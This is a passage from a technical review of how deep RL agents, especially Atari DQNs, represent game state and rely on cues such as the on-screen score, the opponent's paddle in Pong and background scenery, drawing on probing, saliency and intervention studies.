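3. Feed the frames to the encoder and record its output, $h$.
4. For each variable, train a linear classifier on 35,000 frames. It computes $Wh + b$, which gives one score for each of the 256 values a byte can take, and picks the highest.
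5. Test the classifier on 10,000 frames that don't appear in the training set.

A linear classifier can't do much computation, so if it can predict a variable from $h$, then $h$ already encoded that variable in a simple form. The researchers dropped variables that hardly ever change, since a probe could predict those accurately by always outputting the same value.

They measured success with the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where 1 is perfect. Precision ($P$) is how often the probe is right when it guesses a given value, and recall ($R$) is how often it guesses that value when that value is correct.

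Most of the encoders in the study were not trained on reward. The researchers mainly wanted to test their own method, ST-DIM, which trains an encoder to match patches of one frame with patches of the next. But in an appendix they also probed PPO agents trained on reward for 50 million steps. The table gives average scores over the 22 games, on frames from a PPO agent's play.

| Encoder | What training asked of it | Mean F1 |
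|---|---|---|
| No encoder, always guess the most common value | nothing | 0.11 |
| PPO agent | earn reward | 0.27 |
| Untrained network with random weights | nothing | 0.38 |
| Variational autoencoder | compress a frame and redraw it | 0.38 |
| Pixel prediction | predict the next frame | 0.54 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | recognise what comes later | 0.56 |
| ST-DIM | match patches of successive frames | 0.62 |
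| Supervised encoder | predict the labels themselves | 0.78 |

The untrained network scored 0.38 because random filters still preserve much of the picture, so a trained network's probe score means little without this baseline. Some variables are much easier to decode than others. On frames from random play, probes on the untrained network averaged 0.58 for scores, clocks and lives but only 0.19 for small objects such as balls and missiles.

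The PPO agents had lower probe scores than the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, tied with it in Asteroids, and scored higher only in Tennis. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that reward teaches a network the state of the game. The Pong agent's probe score was 0.09, yet it won its games by the maximum 21 points, which it couldn't have done without using the ball's position in some form. The probe tests for the exact value of a byte, while the agent may only need to detect whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

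Training on reward may also remove information that the agent doesn't need. In Montezuma's Revenge, the untrained network scored 0.68 and the PPO agent 0.07. The PPO agent earned no points in the game, so its training did little to reinforce tracking the rooms and keys.

Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary. The encoder in each PPO agent feeds both the policy and the critic, so the scores can't show what the critic alone would retain. The researchers didn't probe any Q-networks, and nobody seems to have published the same scores for an ordinary DQN.

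*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports a similar result for a different kind of agent, trained with PPO and built on a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step to the next. Training also included the task of predicting the agent's own position. Without that task, a decoder could not recover position better than chance, so reward alone was apparently not enough to make the network encode it.

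### A Q-network with readable memory

Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, changed the Q-network itself to make its hidden layer easier to inspect. In their i-DQN, convolutional layers turn the screen into 256 numbers, $h(s)$. The network then compares these with a small memory. For each action, the memory holds 20 keys, each a list of 256 numbers that training can adjust, and each key has a fixed value drawn at random between −25 and 25. The closer $h(s)$ is to a key, the more weight that key's value gets:

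$$w_i^a(s) = \frac{\exp(h(s) \cdot h_i^a)}{\sum_j \exp(h(s) \cdot h_j^a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i^a(s)\, v_i$$

A key for "move right, value 25" represents a typical state in which the agent expects a return of 25 from moving right. During training, a second network also learns to redraw the screen from $h(s)$. Since the keys have the same format as $h(s)$, this network can also turn a key into a picture of the state it represents.

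In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures showed yellow blobs in many places, with a different set for each action. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the blobs are positions of Pac-Man that the network has memorised. To test this, they chose actions by comparing the actual screen with the redrawn keys, pixel by pixel. These actions matched the agent's own choices about 31% of the time, against about 11% for random guessing among nine actions, so the pictures carry some information about the agent's choices but leave most of them unexplained. Annasamy and Sycara say that agreement of 80% to 90% would have suggested that the network had memorised arrangements of objects, and that the gap may come from poor redrawing of the keys.

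They also changed the games by hand. In Ms. Pac-Man, they added one pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, but the agent ignored it and repeated the old moves. In Space Invaders, the agent had a routine of shooting from the far left, which cleared a triangle of ships. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent used the same routine and failed. An agent that based its play on the positions of pellets and ships should have adjusted. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* includes a similar example for an ordinary Double DQN, so the odd memory design is probably not the only cause.

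These are a few hand-picked cases, and the i-DQN had trained on only 10 million frames. Annasamy and Sycara infer from its very confident weights in the Ms. Pac-Man test that $h(s)$ probably didn't encode the pellet at all. This doesn't follow, because the activations could have encoded the pellet without it affecting the Q-values. They could have checked with a probe.

Their t-SNE maps also complicate the earlier account, because a Double DQN's states in Ms. Pac-Man did not separate easily, while the i-DQN's states formed clear groups by action and value.

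### When information is present but unused

A variable that a probe can read may go unused by the network, or it may be readable only because the activations encode a related variable. The second problem can affect even probes for value. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies transformers that learn to find rewards from a record of past experience. A linear decoder could read the value of a location quite accurately from their activations, but the activations also contained the location's coordinates, which alone would let a decoder estimate value fairly well. The paper concludes that the model had probably learned the layout of the environment and not a value function. Similarly, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) warns that some of its value probes probably detect the number of squares the agent will step on, which almost determines the value in Sokoban.

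A Q-network may not use the game state even when it has direct access to it. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) describes Q-networks trained on the console's memory and concludes that the Seaquest agents had not learned to use the oxygen and diver counters stored there. Zahavy's DQN received only the screen as input, yet its hidden layer separated states by oxygen and divers.

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports a related gap in agents built on language models. A linear classifier could often identify from the activations which of two possible actions had the higher value, but this information did not determine what the agents did. A greedy DQN can't have this gap between value and action, because it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. But it can easily encode the ball's position or the oxygen level without using that information to choose actions.

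The last hidden layer of a DQN can hold a lot of information that the agent doesn't use, since its 512 activations determine at most 18 Q-values. Changing the activations in a direction orthogonal to all 18 weight vectors doesn't change any Q-value, so at least 494 of the 512 dimensions have no effect on the output. A probe could recover the oxygen level perfectly from those dimensions even if removing that information would not change how the agent plays.

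### Control tasks and interventions

Researchers can use a control task to check whether a probe succeeds because of what the network encodes or because of what the probe itself learns. Suppose a probe can tell whether the ball is in the left or right half of the screen. For the control, they assign each possible ball position at random to one of two groups and train the same kind of probe to predict the group. If the control probe does equally well, the original probe may have just memorised individual positions. If it does much worse, that suggests the network's activations are organised by left and right.

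*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses this check in tasks where the agent has to keep track of a hidden state. It also corrects for easy guesses with a measure called recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}$$

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. If that alone gives 80%, a probe with 90% accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5. The paper also probes on random play as well as on the agent's own games, because an agent that always stays in a few familiar states makes its state easy to predict, which can look like good tracking.

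Testing whether the network uses the information the probe finds requires intervening on the activations. *When Does Reward Teach State?* shifts the activations in the direction that the probe associates with another state. It then checks whether the greedy action changes as it should for that state, and compares the effect with that of a random shift of the same size.

In the last hidden layer of a DQN, the result of such a shift is easy to calculate. Moving the activations by an amount $\alpha$ along a direction $v$ gives

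$$\Delta Q(s,a) = \alpha \, w_a \cdot v$$

Suppose $v$ is the direction a probe uses for "the ball is further left", and $w_a \cdot v$ is 0.3 for moving left and −0.2 for moving right. Adding $v$ to the hidden activations raises the Q-value of moving left by 0.3 and lowers that of moving right by 0.2. If moving right had been ahead by 0.4, the agent would now move left. If $w_a \cdot v$ were 0.3 for every action, all the Q-values would rise by the same amount and the agent's choice would not change.

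Another method, activation patching, runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces some of the base activations with those from the source, and lets the rest of the computation continue. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes this general procedure. In a DQN, replacing an entire layer would reproduce the source's Q-values, because everything after that layer depends on it alone. A useful test therefore has to replace only some units or directions.

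*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several problems with patching. The edit may change correlated variables together, or create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. If the network computes the same thing in two places, changing one of them may have no effect. In Breakout, patching activations from a state with an open tunnel into a state without one would probably also carry over the number of missing bricks. The paper therefore recommends comparing the result with patches from unrelated states.

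### Recent work on related networks

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions and scores from the networks' hidden states, and shifting those states along the probes' directions changed the networks' predictions accordingly. This is good evidence that the networks use the information. But they are trained to predict what happens next on the screen, which requires keeping track of the objects, while a value network's training does not require this.

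Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) argue in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* that a critic has to develop an implicit model of its world to predict return well. They alter an observed state slightly, record how the value estimate changes, and conclude that a model has formed after enough training. This tests how the output depends on the state but provides weaker evidence about the hidden layers, since a critic could respond sensibly to a moved object by using many separate learned patterns instead of a general description of the game.

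Others have used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will have a simple meaning. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied one to an agent that sorts shapes into buckets under a hidden rule. The agent first imitated recorded moves and then trained with an actor-critic method. Individual features had clear meanings. One was active early in an episode when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a guess that is right under one of the two possible rules.

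Tan and colleagues' results concern the policy, not the critic. The autoencoder's training also included a term for predicting the agent's action scores. Features that matched the chosen bucket covered every decision of that kind in the test data, but this is partly what the extra term trained the autoencoder to do. They did not report changing any features to see whether the agent's moves changed.

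Nobody seems to have published a sparse autoencoder study of Q-networks or critics yet, or activation edits on an ordinary Atari DQN. Much of the material needed to test such edits is available. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) analyses trained agents, including the DQN descendant Ape-X, together with the console's memory. With the labels from Anand and colleagues, a researcher could train a probe for the ball on such a network, shift the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the greedy action changes.

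## The view that values rest on cues such as the on-screen score

A value network can also estimate the return from cues, which are screen features that predict reward in training but don't influence it. A change to the game can separate a cue from reward. Researchers have studied the score display more than most other cues in Atari games. It appears in the same place in every frame, and the 2015 DQN receives it as input, though the cropped 2013 input probably left it out.

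### A counter that predicts reward without producing it

The on-screen score shows the reward the agent has already collected, and the reward still to come is the final score minus the current one. If an agent's games usually end at about the same total, the current score therefore indicates how much reward is left, even though changing the displayed digits wouldn't add or remove any points.

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor with ten pellets, each worth 1, and eats one per step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the game ends after the last pellet. With $n$ pellets left, the return is

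$$V(n) = 1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1} = \frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9}$$

The value $V(n)$ with $n$ pellets left is 6.51 at the start and 1.00 just before the last pellet. In every training game, a counter on the screen shows $c = 10 - n$. A network that computes $V(10-c)$ from the counter, without using the pellets, is exactly right on every training frame. Its loss is zero, so further training does not push it to use the pellets.

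Now set the counter to 9 while all ten pellets are still there. The network outputs 1.00, and the true value is 6.51.

If the network underestimates every action by the same 5.51, the greedy action doesn't change. It can also stay the same when the errors differ. Suppose the agent can also wait for a step, which delays every reward and has a true value of $0.9 \times 6.51 = 5.86$. The network that reads the counter gives 1.00 for eating and 0.90 for waiting, so the agent still eats. But the gap between the two values is now 0.10 instead of 0.65, so a smaller error elsewhere in the network could reverse the choice.

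The problem is worse if the network has learned to use the counter to choose actions. Suppose the corridor forks after the fifth pellet and the pellets continue to the left. The counter always shows 5 at the fork, so the network could learn to value turning left whenever the counter shows 5. If someone changes the counter to 4, the agent may walk past the turn.

At DQN's discount factor of 0.99, the amount of reward left matters less in a long game. If an agent eats a pellet at every decision, 500 remaining pellets are worth 99.3 and 400 are worth 98.2, so knowing the score adds little until the level is nearly over. Before that, if rewards come faster at some stages of the game than at others, the score could still help by indicating the current stage.

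### Score pixels in deep Q-networks

Zahavy and colleagues provide the only direct evidence from ordinary DQNs. They found that the score digits stood out in saliency maps for several games, and concluded that DQN bases its estimates on these pixels.

Zahavy and colleagues also suggest that relying on the score could cause trouble in games that repeat. When a player clears all the bricks in Breakout, a new wall appears, and only the score distinguishes the second screen from the first. This is the pellet example arising in normal play, since the bricks are back but the score is still high. The best agents of the time scored about 450 points, and Zahavy and colleagues put the maximum at 896, or 448 per screen. They conjecture that agents fail to carry their skill over to the second screen because they have overfitted to the score.

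The saliency maps offer only limited support for this view because they measure how the value estimate responds to tiny changes in brightness. They don't show how much the estimate would change if the score read 432 instead of 000, or whether the greedy action would change.

The stall at 450 points has other possible explanations. Zahavy and colleagues themselves observed that with few bricks left, the ball often settles into a fixed path that misses them, so the agent gets stuck before it finishes the first screen. An agent that rarely reaches the second screen also has few examples of it to learn from.

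Later agents did learn the second screen. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) reports that its PPO-based agents came close to 864 points in the standard game but never exceeded it, which suggests that the true maximum is 864, or 432 points per screen. The standard game shows the score, so the display doesn't always prevent an agent from mastering a second screen. However, these agents choose actions with a policy, not by Q-values.

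In the same work, when a game reached 864 points, the researchers overwrote the score in the emulator's memory with 432, and the game put the bricks back. The score in memory therefore affects future reward in Breakout, because it determines when the game builds a new wall. A clean test of the conjecture has to change the digits on the screen without changing the score in memory.

Zahavy and colleagues never trained the comparison agent without score pixels that they had suggested.

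### Changing the score in Amidar

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, changed the score displayed in the game Amidar and watched how an agent played. In Amidar, the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The agent was trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, and used the convolutional layers of the 2015 DQN.

Saliency maps of this agent often highlighted the score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with higher reward, or, because the game is deterministic, it might have learned a kind of lookup table that links each score to an action.

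To test whether the agent used the score as a guide, researchers ran the game in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games with an editable game state. They altered the score in four ways and averaged the results over 50 samples of up to 1,000 time steps. They also measured how salient the score was and correlated the change in saliency with the change in reward. The table gives the results for object saliency, which measures how much the output changes when an object is masked.

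| Intervention | What happened to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | set to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Random varying | set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed | held at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Decremented | started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

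All four interventions changed the total reward, usually because the agent died early. Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and the random scores, where the numbers no longer follow any order, as the interventions that made the agent play worse. The saliency of the score hardly changed under any of the four.

The paper's text and table disagree about the correlations. According to the text, all but one were statistically insignificant, but in the table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. This makes little practical difference, because even the largest correlation, 0.274, accounts for under 8% of the variance. The p-values also seem to have been calculated as if neighbouring time steps were independent, which they aren't.

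Freezing the score harmed the agent's play less than randomizing it, which doesn't fit very well with the view that the agent chooses its moves strictly by looking up the score. Perhaps sudden jumps in the score disrupt the policy. In normal play, the digits change slightly or not at all between neighbouring frames, and only the resets and random scores regularly produce large jumps. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

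This experiment changes the digits while leaving the passages and enemies as they were, so it shows that a trained agent's play can depend on the score display. The saliency maps in *Graying the black box* could not show this. But the agent's play comes from the policy output, and Atrey and colleagues didn't report what happened to the critic's estimates. A Q-network trained on Amidar might depend on the score display just as much, more or not at all.

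### How a score becomes a clock

The lookup-table idea relies on determinism. Without added randomness, the same actions from the same starting point produce the same frames, so an agent that always plays the same way sees the same game every time. A score of 120 then identifies a particular stretch of that game, including where the enemies are and which way the agent should turn next. The score can therefore show how far the game has progressed, although it changes only when the agent earns points.

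Researchers often vary the start of each game to prevent this. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the player does nothing for the first 0 to 90 steps of each game. This is a weak safeguard on its own, because if the agent and the game are deterministic after that, there are at most 91 different games, and a network could memorise them all.

DQN's own random actions disturb the clock more. If each decision has a 10% chance of being random, a stretch of 50 decisions (a little over three seconds of play) has a 0.5% chance of containing no random actions. Long stretches of play therefore rarely repeat exactly during training. This makes it harder for the network to use the score as a precise clock, although the score can still show roughly how far the game has progressed.

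*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommended a stronger remedy called sticky actions. On every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The same sequence of choices then leads to different games, so the agent can't rely on a memorised sequence, and a given score no longer determines where the enemies are.

With sticky actions, the score still indicates how many rewards are left. In the corridor, the agent may occasionally lose a step, but the counter still equals ten minus the number of remaining pellets, so a network that relies on the counter would still estimate the return correctly. That relationship fails only if the pellets come back while the counter stays high, as the bricks do on Breakout's second screen.

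### Sonic and observational overfitting

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent could learn from the scoreboard alone. They trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where moving forward earns reward, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner, along with parts of the background. When the researchers hid everything except the scoreboard, the agent still reached the same training reward of 5,000.

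An agent that could see only the scoreboard, and not the ground, the enemies or Sonic himself, still did well in training. Presumably it had memorised what to do at each reading of the timer and score. This doesn't show that an agent that sees the whole screen relies on the scoreboard.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. On levels not seen in training, the average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a network with the 2015 DQN's convolutional design, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA network. These gains are small but probably real, since the standard deviation between runs was 40. Training reward was 5,000, so hiding the scoreboard closed only about 2% to 3% of the gap between training and test. The agents must have had other, larger problems with new levels.

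Song and colleagues call this kind of failure observational overfitting. An agent overfits in this way when it relies on properties of the picture that are irrelevant to how the game works. To study it, they keep the underlying game fixed, with its states, actions, rewards and transitions, and change only how each state looks. In level $\theta$, the agent sees

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

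Here $f(s)$ is the part of the picture that depends on the state in the same way in every level, such as the character, the monsters and the items. The part $g_\theta(s)$ also depends on the state, but differently in each level. The function $h$ combines the two into one picture. The agent trains on a sample of levels. Its generalization gap is the average reward on those levels minus the expected reward over all levels.

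The pellet example shows why training may leave some weight on the cue. Suppose a network has two inputs, the value worked out from the pellets and the value worked out from the counter, and outputs

$$\hat V = \alpha\, V(n) + (1-\alpha)\, V(10-c)$$

In training, the two inputs are always equal, so every choice of $\alpha$ gives zero error. If a linear model starts with both weights at zero, gradient descent changes them by the same amount at each step, and both end at 0.5. When the counter reads 9 with ten pellets left, this model outputs 3.76, about halfway between the correct value and the value implied by the counter.

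Song and colleagues prove a related result for the simplest, one-step version of a standard linear control problem. Many policies perform perfectly on a single training level, including some that rely partly on $g_\theta$. Gradient descent from random starting weights can't remove that reliance, so a generalization gap must remain. In their experiments with the full problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs, and adding or widening layers reduced it.

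An ordinary Atari DQN trains on one game that always looks the same, which corresponds to a single level $\theta$. This training doesn't penalise the network for relying on $g_\theta$. Researchers usually test the agent on the same game, where the cue still works, so a high test score doesn't rule out observational overfitting.

A network's design also affects how readily it learns from level-specific cues. In one test, Song and colleagues showed policies only the level-specific part of artificial pictures, $g_\theta$, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. The 2015 DQN's convolutional design memorised the most, managing 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA managed 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA couldn't manage even 2. These results concern policies, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the benefits of larger networks extend to Q-learning.

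### A reward model that reads the score

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined reward models, which are networks that predict the immediate reward. These are useful when nobody can write the reward as a formula. They trained one on Breakout and one on Seaquest, using the same four grey frames that a DQN receives and the correct reward for each step. To see which parts of the screen mattered, they blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed.

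The Breakout model depended mostly on the ball, while the Seaquest model depended mostly on the score display, because the two games update their scores at different times. Seaquest updates its score in the same step as the reward, so a model can detect a reward from a change in the digits without identifying them. Breakout updates its score one step later, which is too late for a model to detect the reward this way.

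Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by removing the score from the screen. The Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier. Michaud and colleagues recommend hiding the score whenever researchers test reward-learning methods. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* had already replaced the digits with a black background.

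A Q-network can't use this trick, because it has to estimate the return before the action produces its reward. At that point, the digits show only past rewards, so the network would have to use them as a tally or a clock. The result does show that the digits remain clear enough after the image is shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels for a convolutional network to detect changes in them, and that a network will learn to use them when they help.

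In the same study, Michaud and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million steps with the score shown or hidden, using either the true reward or the reward model's predictions. This comparison is closer to the experiment that nobody had run on DQNs. The table gives the agents' true returns.

| Game | Reward used in training | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | true reward | 360.3 | 258.5 |
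| Breakout | reward model | 141.9 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | true reward | 1,746 | 934 |
| Seaquest | reward model | 712 | 540 |

Agents did worse without the score in all four comparisons. In Seaquest, the reward model's noisier predictions could explain the difference between the agents that learned from it with and without the display. In Breakout, though, the model's predictions didn't change when the score disappeared, and the agents trained on the true reward didn't depend on a model. The display may have been useful to those agents as an input.

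But Michaud and colleagues give no error bars, and PPO's results can vary a lot between runs. The comparison also can't show whether the display helped the policy or the critic. The lower scores don't conflict with the Sonic result, because a cue that helps an agent in the game it trained on can hurt it in levels it has never seen.

### The missing experiment on DQNs

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of DQNs trained with and without the score display. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) comes closest. It examines whether a Q-network can learn from another agent's games when it can't see everything that agent saw. The demonstrator, an actor-critic agent, saw the full screen. Saliency maps suggested that in Pong it attended to the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, so the researchers hid both from the learners.

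One of the learners, a DQN that played the masked game itself, was losing at Pong by an average of 20.8 points after a million steps, no better than random play. The mask hid the opponent as well as the score, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the score.

In six of Li and colleagues' twelve games, the mask covered only the score and the remaining lives. The same kind of DQN scored 2.2 in Breakout, where random play scores 1.7, and 237 in Seaquest, where random play scores 68. These DQNs were trained for a million steps, and Li and colleagues mention that the DQNs usually started to improve after about 3 million, so the low scores may largely reflect short training. The paper doesn't report a DQN trained for a million steps on the full screen, so the scores aren't strong evidence that a DQN needs the display.

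The paper's own method, Causal-DQN, learned from the demonstrator's games by estimating a lower bound on each Q-value, assuming the worst about any action the demonstrator didn't take. With the score and lives hidden, it scored 131 points in Breakout and 980 in Seaquest. In Pong, with the opponent hidden as well, it won by the maximum 21 points. A Q-network can therefore play these games fairly well without seeing the score, but a network that does see the score may still rely on it.

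Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games, and Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have overfitted to irrelevant parts of the screen. The six games in which only the score and lives are hidden give this explanation less support, because Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in two of them, Amidar and KungFuMaster, and did worse in the other four.

A proper test would train several DQNs on the full screen and several with only the score covered, for the same number of steps. It would then repaint only the score digits in all four input frames given to the full-screen networks, to show how much their Q-values depend on the score and whether their greedy actions do too. In Breakout, the most informative frames would come from the start of the second screen, with the digits repainted to zero. A network that relied on the score should then give the same values as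 at the start of the first screen.

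## Opponents, backgrounds and level details as value cues

Causal-DQN won at Pong without seeing its opponent, so an agent can play well using only the ball and its own paddle. But most agents that see the opponent come to depend on it, and their scores drop sharply when someone hides it or changes how it moves.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered this while building agents whose decisions people can read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). Their agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of the objects on the screen and compute relations between them, such as vertical distance. A small network learns with PPO to choose actions from these relations. The researchers then convert this network into a decision tree, which picks an action through a series of yes-or-no questions.

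The tree for Pong compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball vertically with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball was 0.996, so an agent that copies the opponent's height will usually be near the ball's height.

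Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the SCoBots preferred the paddle because the ball flickers. This explanation would be weaker for a DQN with the 2015 preprocessing, which merges neighbouring frames to remove flicker.

The researchers then tested agents on two modified versions of the game. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, it stops moving after it returns the ball. Convolutional agents trained with PPO averaged 16.4 points in normal Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the maximum is 21. With the opponent invisible, both these agents and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play. Delfosse and colleagues report similar drops for several DQNs, one of which easily beat the visible opponent but couldn't return the ball when the opponent was hidden.

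In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml and colleagues took agents trained on normal Pong and scored them, without further training, on the version with the frozen opponent.

| Agent | Type | Normal Pong | Opponent frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Q-network | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | Q-network | 20 | −16 |
| Iterated DQN | Q-network | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | Q-network that predicts a distribution of returns | 5 | −13 |
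| PPO | actor-critic | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | actor-critic | 9 | 6 |

(Iterated DQN trains a sequence of Q-functions, each serving as the target for the next. It has nothing to do with Annasamy and Sycara's i-DQN.)

For the Q-networks, these scores are evidence about the values, because freezing the opponent must have changed which action had the highest Q-value often enough to turn near-perfect wins into heavy losses. The PPO result shows only that the policy depends on the opponent.

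The scores don't show how a DQN uses the opponent. It may copy the opponent's height, as the SCoBots did. But the network also never saw a still paddle with the ball approaching during training, so that image could disrupt the Q-values in some other way. A sharper test would keep the ball fixed, place the opponent's paddle at several heights, and check whether the greedy action follows the paddle. Neither paper reports this test.

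The evidence of copying is stronger for the SCoBots, because the researchers could read the comparison in the decision tree and also remove it. SCoBots trained without the opponent in their list of objects played both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent.

When the researchers added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, the trained agents also no longer relied on the opponent. A random agent needs about 2,230 steps to score a point in Pong, but with the added reward, a starting agent scored about every 820 steps. The opponent's influence as a cue therefore depends partly on how directly the reward is tied to the ball.

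The opponent's paddle is an awkward example of a cue because its position also affects the return. A shot is more likely to score if the opponent is far from where the ball will arrive. An accurate value network should therefore use the opponent's position, but the agents mistakenly used it to decide where to put their own paddle.

Before these tests, importance maps (also called saliency maps) of PPO agents and DQNs had highlighted the ball and both paddles. Sensible play could produce such a map, but so could an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

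### The dawn sky in Enduro

The opponent cue came to light through a change to the game. Another claim about a Q-network's cues, made five years earlier, rests on pictures alone. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, added an attention module to Rainbow, the descendant of DQN. The module gives each position in the last convolutional layer a score for importance, and the network multiplies the features there by the score:

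$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} P_n \odot I$$

Here $I$ is a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 64 features at each, and $P_n$ is a map of importance scores over the same grid. With $N = 2$, the agent has two maps, which the researchers call gazes. To draw a gaze, they find the highest score in the map and mark every input pixel that affects it.

This agent played Enduro, a racing game in which the player must pass a set number of cars each day. One gaze usually followed the player's car, and the other followed the cars ahead. When about 13 cars remained, the second gaze moved to the counter at the bottom of the screen. After the agent passed the last car, flags replaced the counter and no more reward was available until the next day. Both gazes then settled on the flags, and the agent stopped driving.

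Shortly before the next race, the agent accelerated again although the flags were still up, and one gaze covered some mountains and the sky. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent recognised dawn from the light grey sky and orange mountains, and that this scenery had become important for predicting value because new rewards follow dawn.

This is plausible, because discounting makes a correct value estimate rise as the race approaches. The flags stay the same and the network sees only four frames, so the timing must come from something else that changes on the screen, and the light is an obvious candidate.

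Yang and colleagues did not test the claim by changing the sky, however, and the picture supports it only weakly:

- The network receives grey frames, so it could not have used the orange colour, only its brightness.
- Each position in the last convolutional layer draws on nearly a fifth of the whole frame, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures can't pick out individual objects.
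- The marked pixels are those that affect the *attention score*. The picture doesn't measure how much they affect the Q-values.

One could test this by repainting the sky at its dawn brightness while the flags are up and the next race is still far off. If the Q-values rise and the agent accelerates, the agent is using the sky's brightness to judge how soon the next race will start. As with the score in Breakout, the test would have to change only the picture, not the game's own clock.

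### Removing the background

HackAtari, a collection of modified games built by Blüml and colleagues, includes a version of the shooting game StarGunner without the mountains in the background. The effect on Q-networks varied widely. M-DQN's score fell from 63,181 to 58,931 and DQN's from 59,269 to 50,838, while iterated DQN's fell from 55,411 to 9,726. When the mountains remained but stopped moving, iterated DQN scored 53,965, close to normal. Removing the mountains did not affect IMPALA.

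A value cue has to vary with the return, as the light in Enduro does. Iterated DQN clearly depended on the mountains in some way, but if they were on the screen throughout training, their presence couldn't have helped the network predict reward. Removing them may have changed the activations of many filters at once, and therefore the Q-values.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) removed the background during training as well. Their method draws a box around each object and blanks out everything else. They trained PPO agents on several versions of this input for 40 million frames and then ran them on the modified Pong games.

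| What the agent receives | Normal Pong | Opponent frozen | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grey frames | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects as they look, blank background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| A separate picture for each kind of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by kind of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A list of object positions and properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

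The masked pictures still show the opponent, so these agents could have used the cue, but they depended on it much less. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks favour local patterns. That would make the ball, which touches the agent's paddle, a stronger cue than the opponent, which is on the other side of the screen. It would also explain why agents given the list did so badly, since they can read the opponent's height as easily as the ball's.

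But the agents with ordinary grey frames also used convolutional networks, so a preference for local patterns can't be the whole explanation. Chance in training may also contribute. When the opponent was frozen, the confidence interval for the agents with white boxes ran from −2 to 20, so some of them may have learned to rely on the opponent while others followed the ball.

Masking can also make an agent more dependent on memorised details. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and must avoid the banks, which the masks remove. In the ordinary game, the masked agents scored between 7,900 and 8,200, about the same as agents that could see the banks. They had apparently memorised the river's course. On a straight river, their scores fell to between 2,700 and 2,950, while the agents that saw the banks still scored 6,689.

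The masked agents coped well with changes in the games' appearance but remained vulnerable to changes in game mechanics. All of them were PPO agents, so these experiments can't show whether masking would make a DQN's Q-values depend less on the opponent. The input format would suit a DQN, and this would be easy to test.

### When predicting the return requires level details

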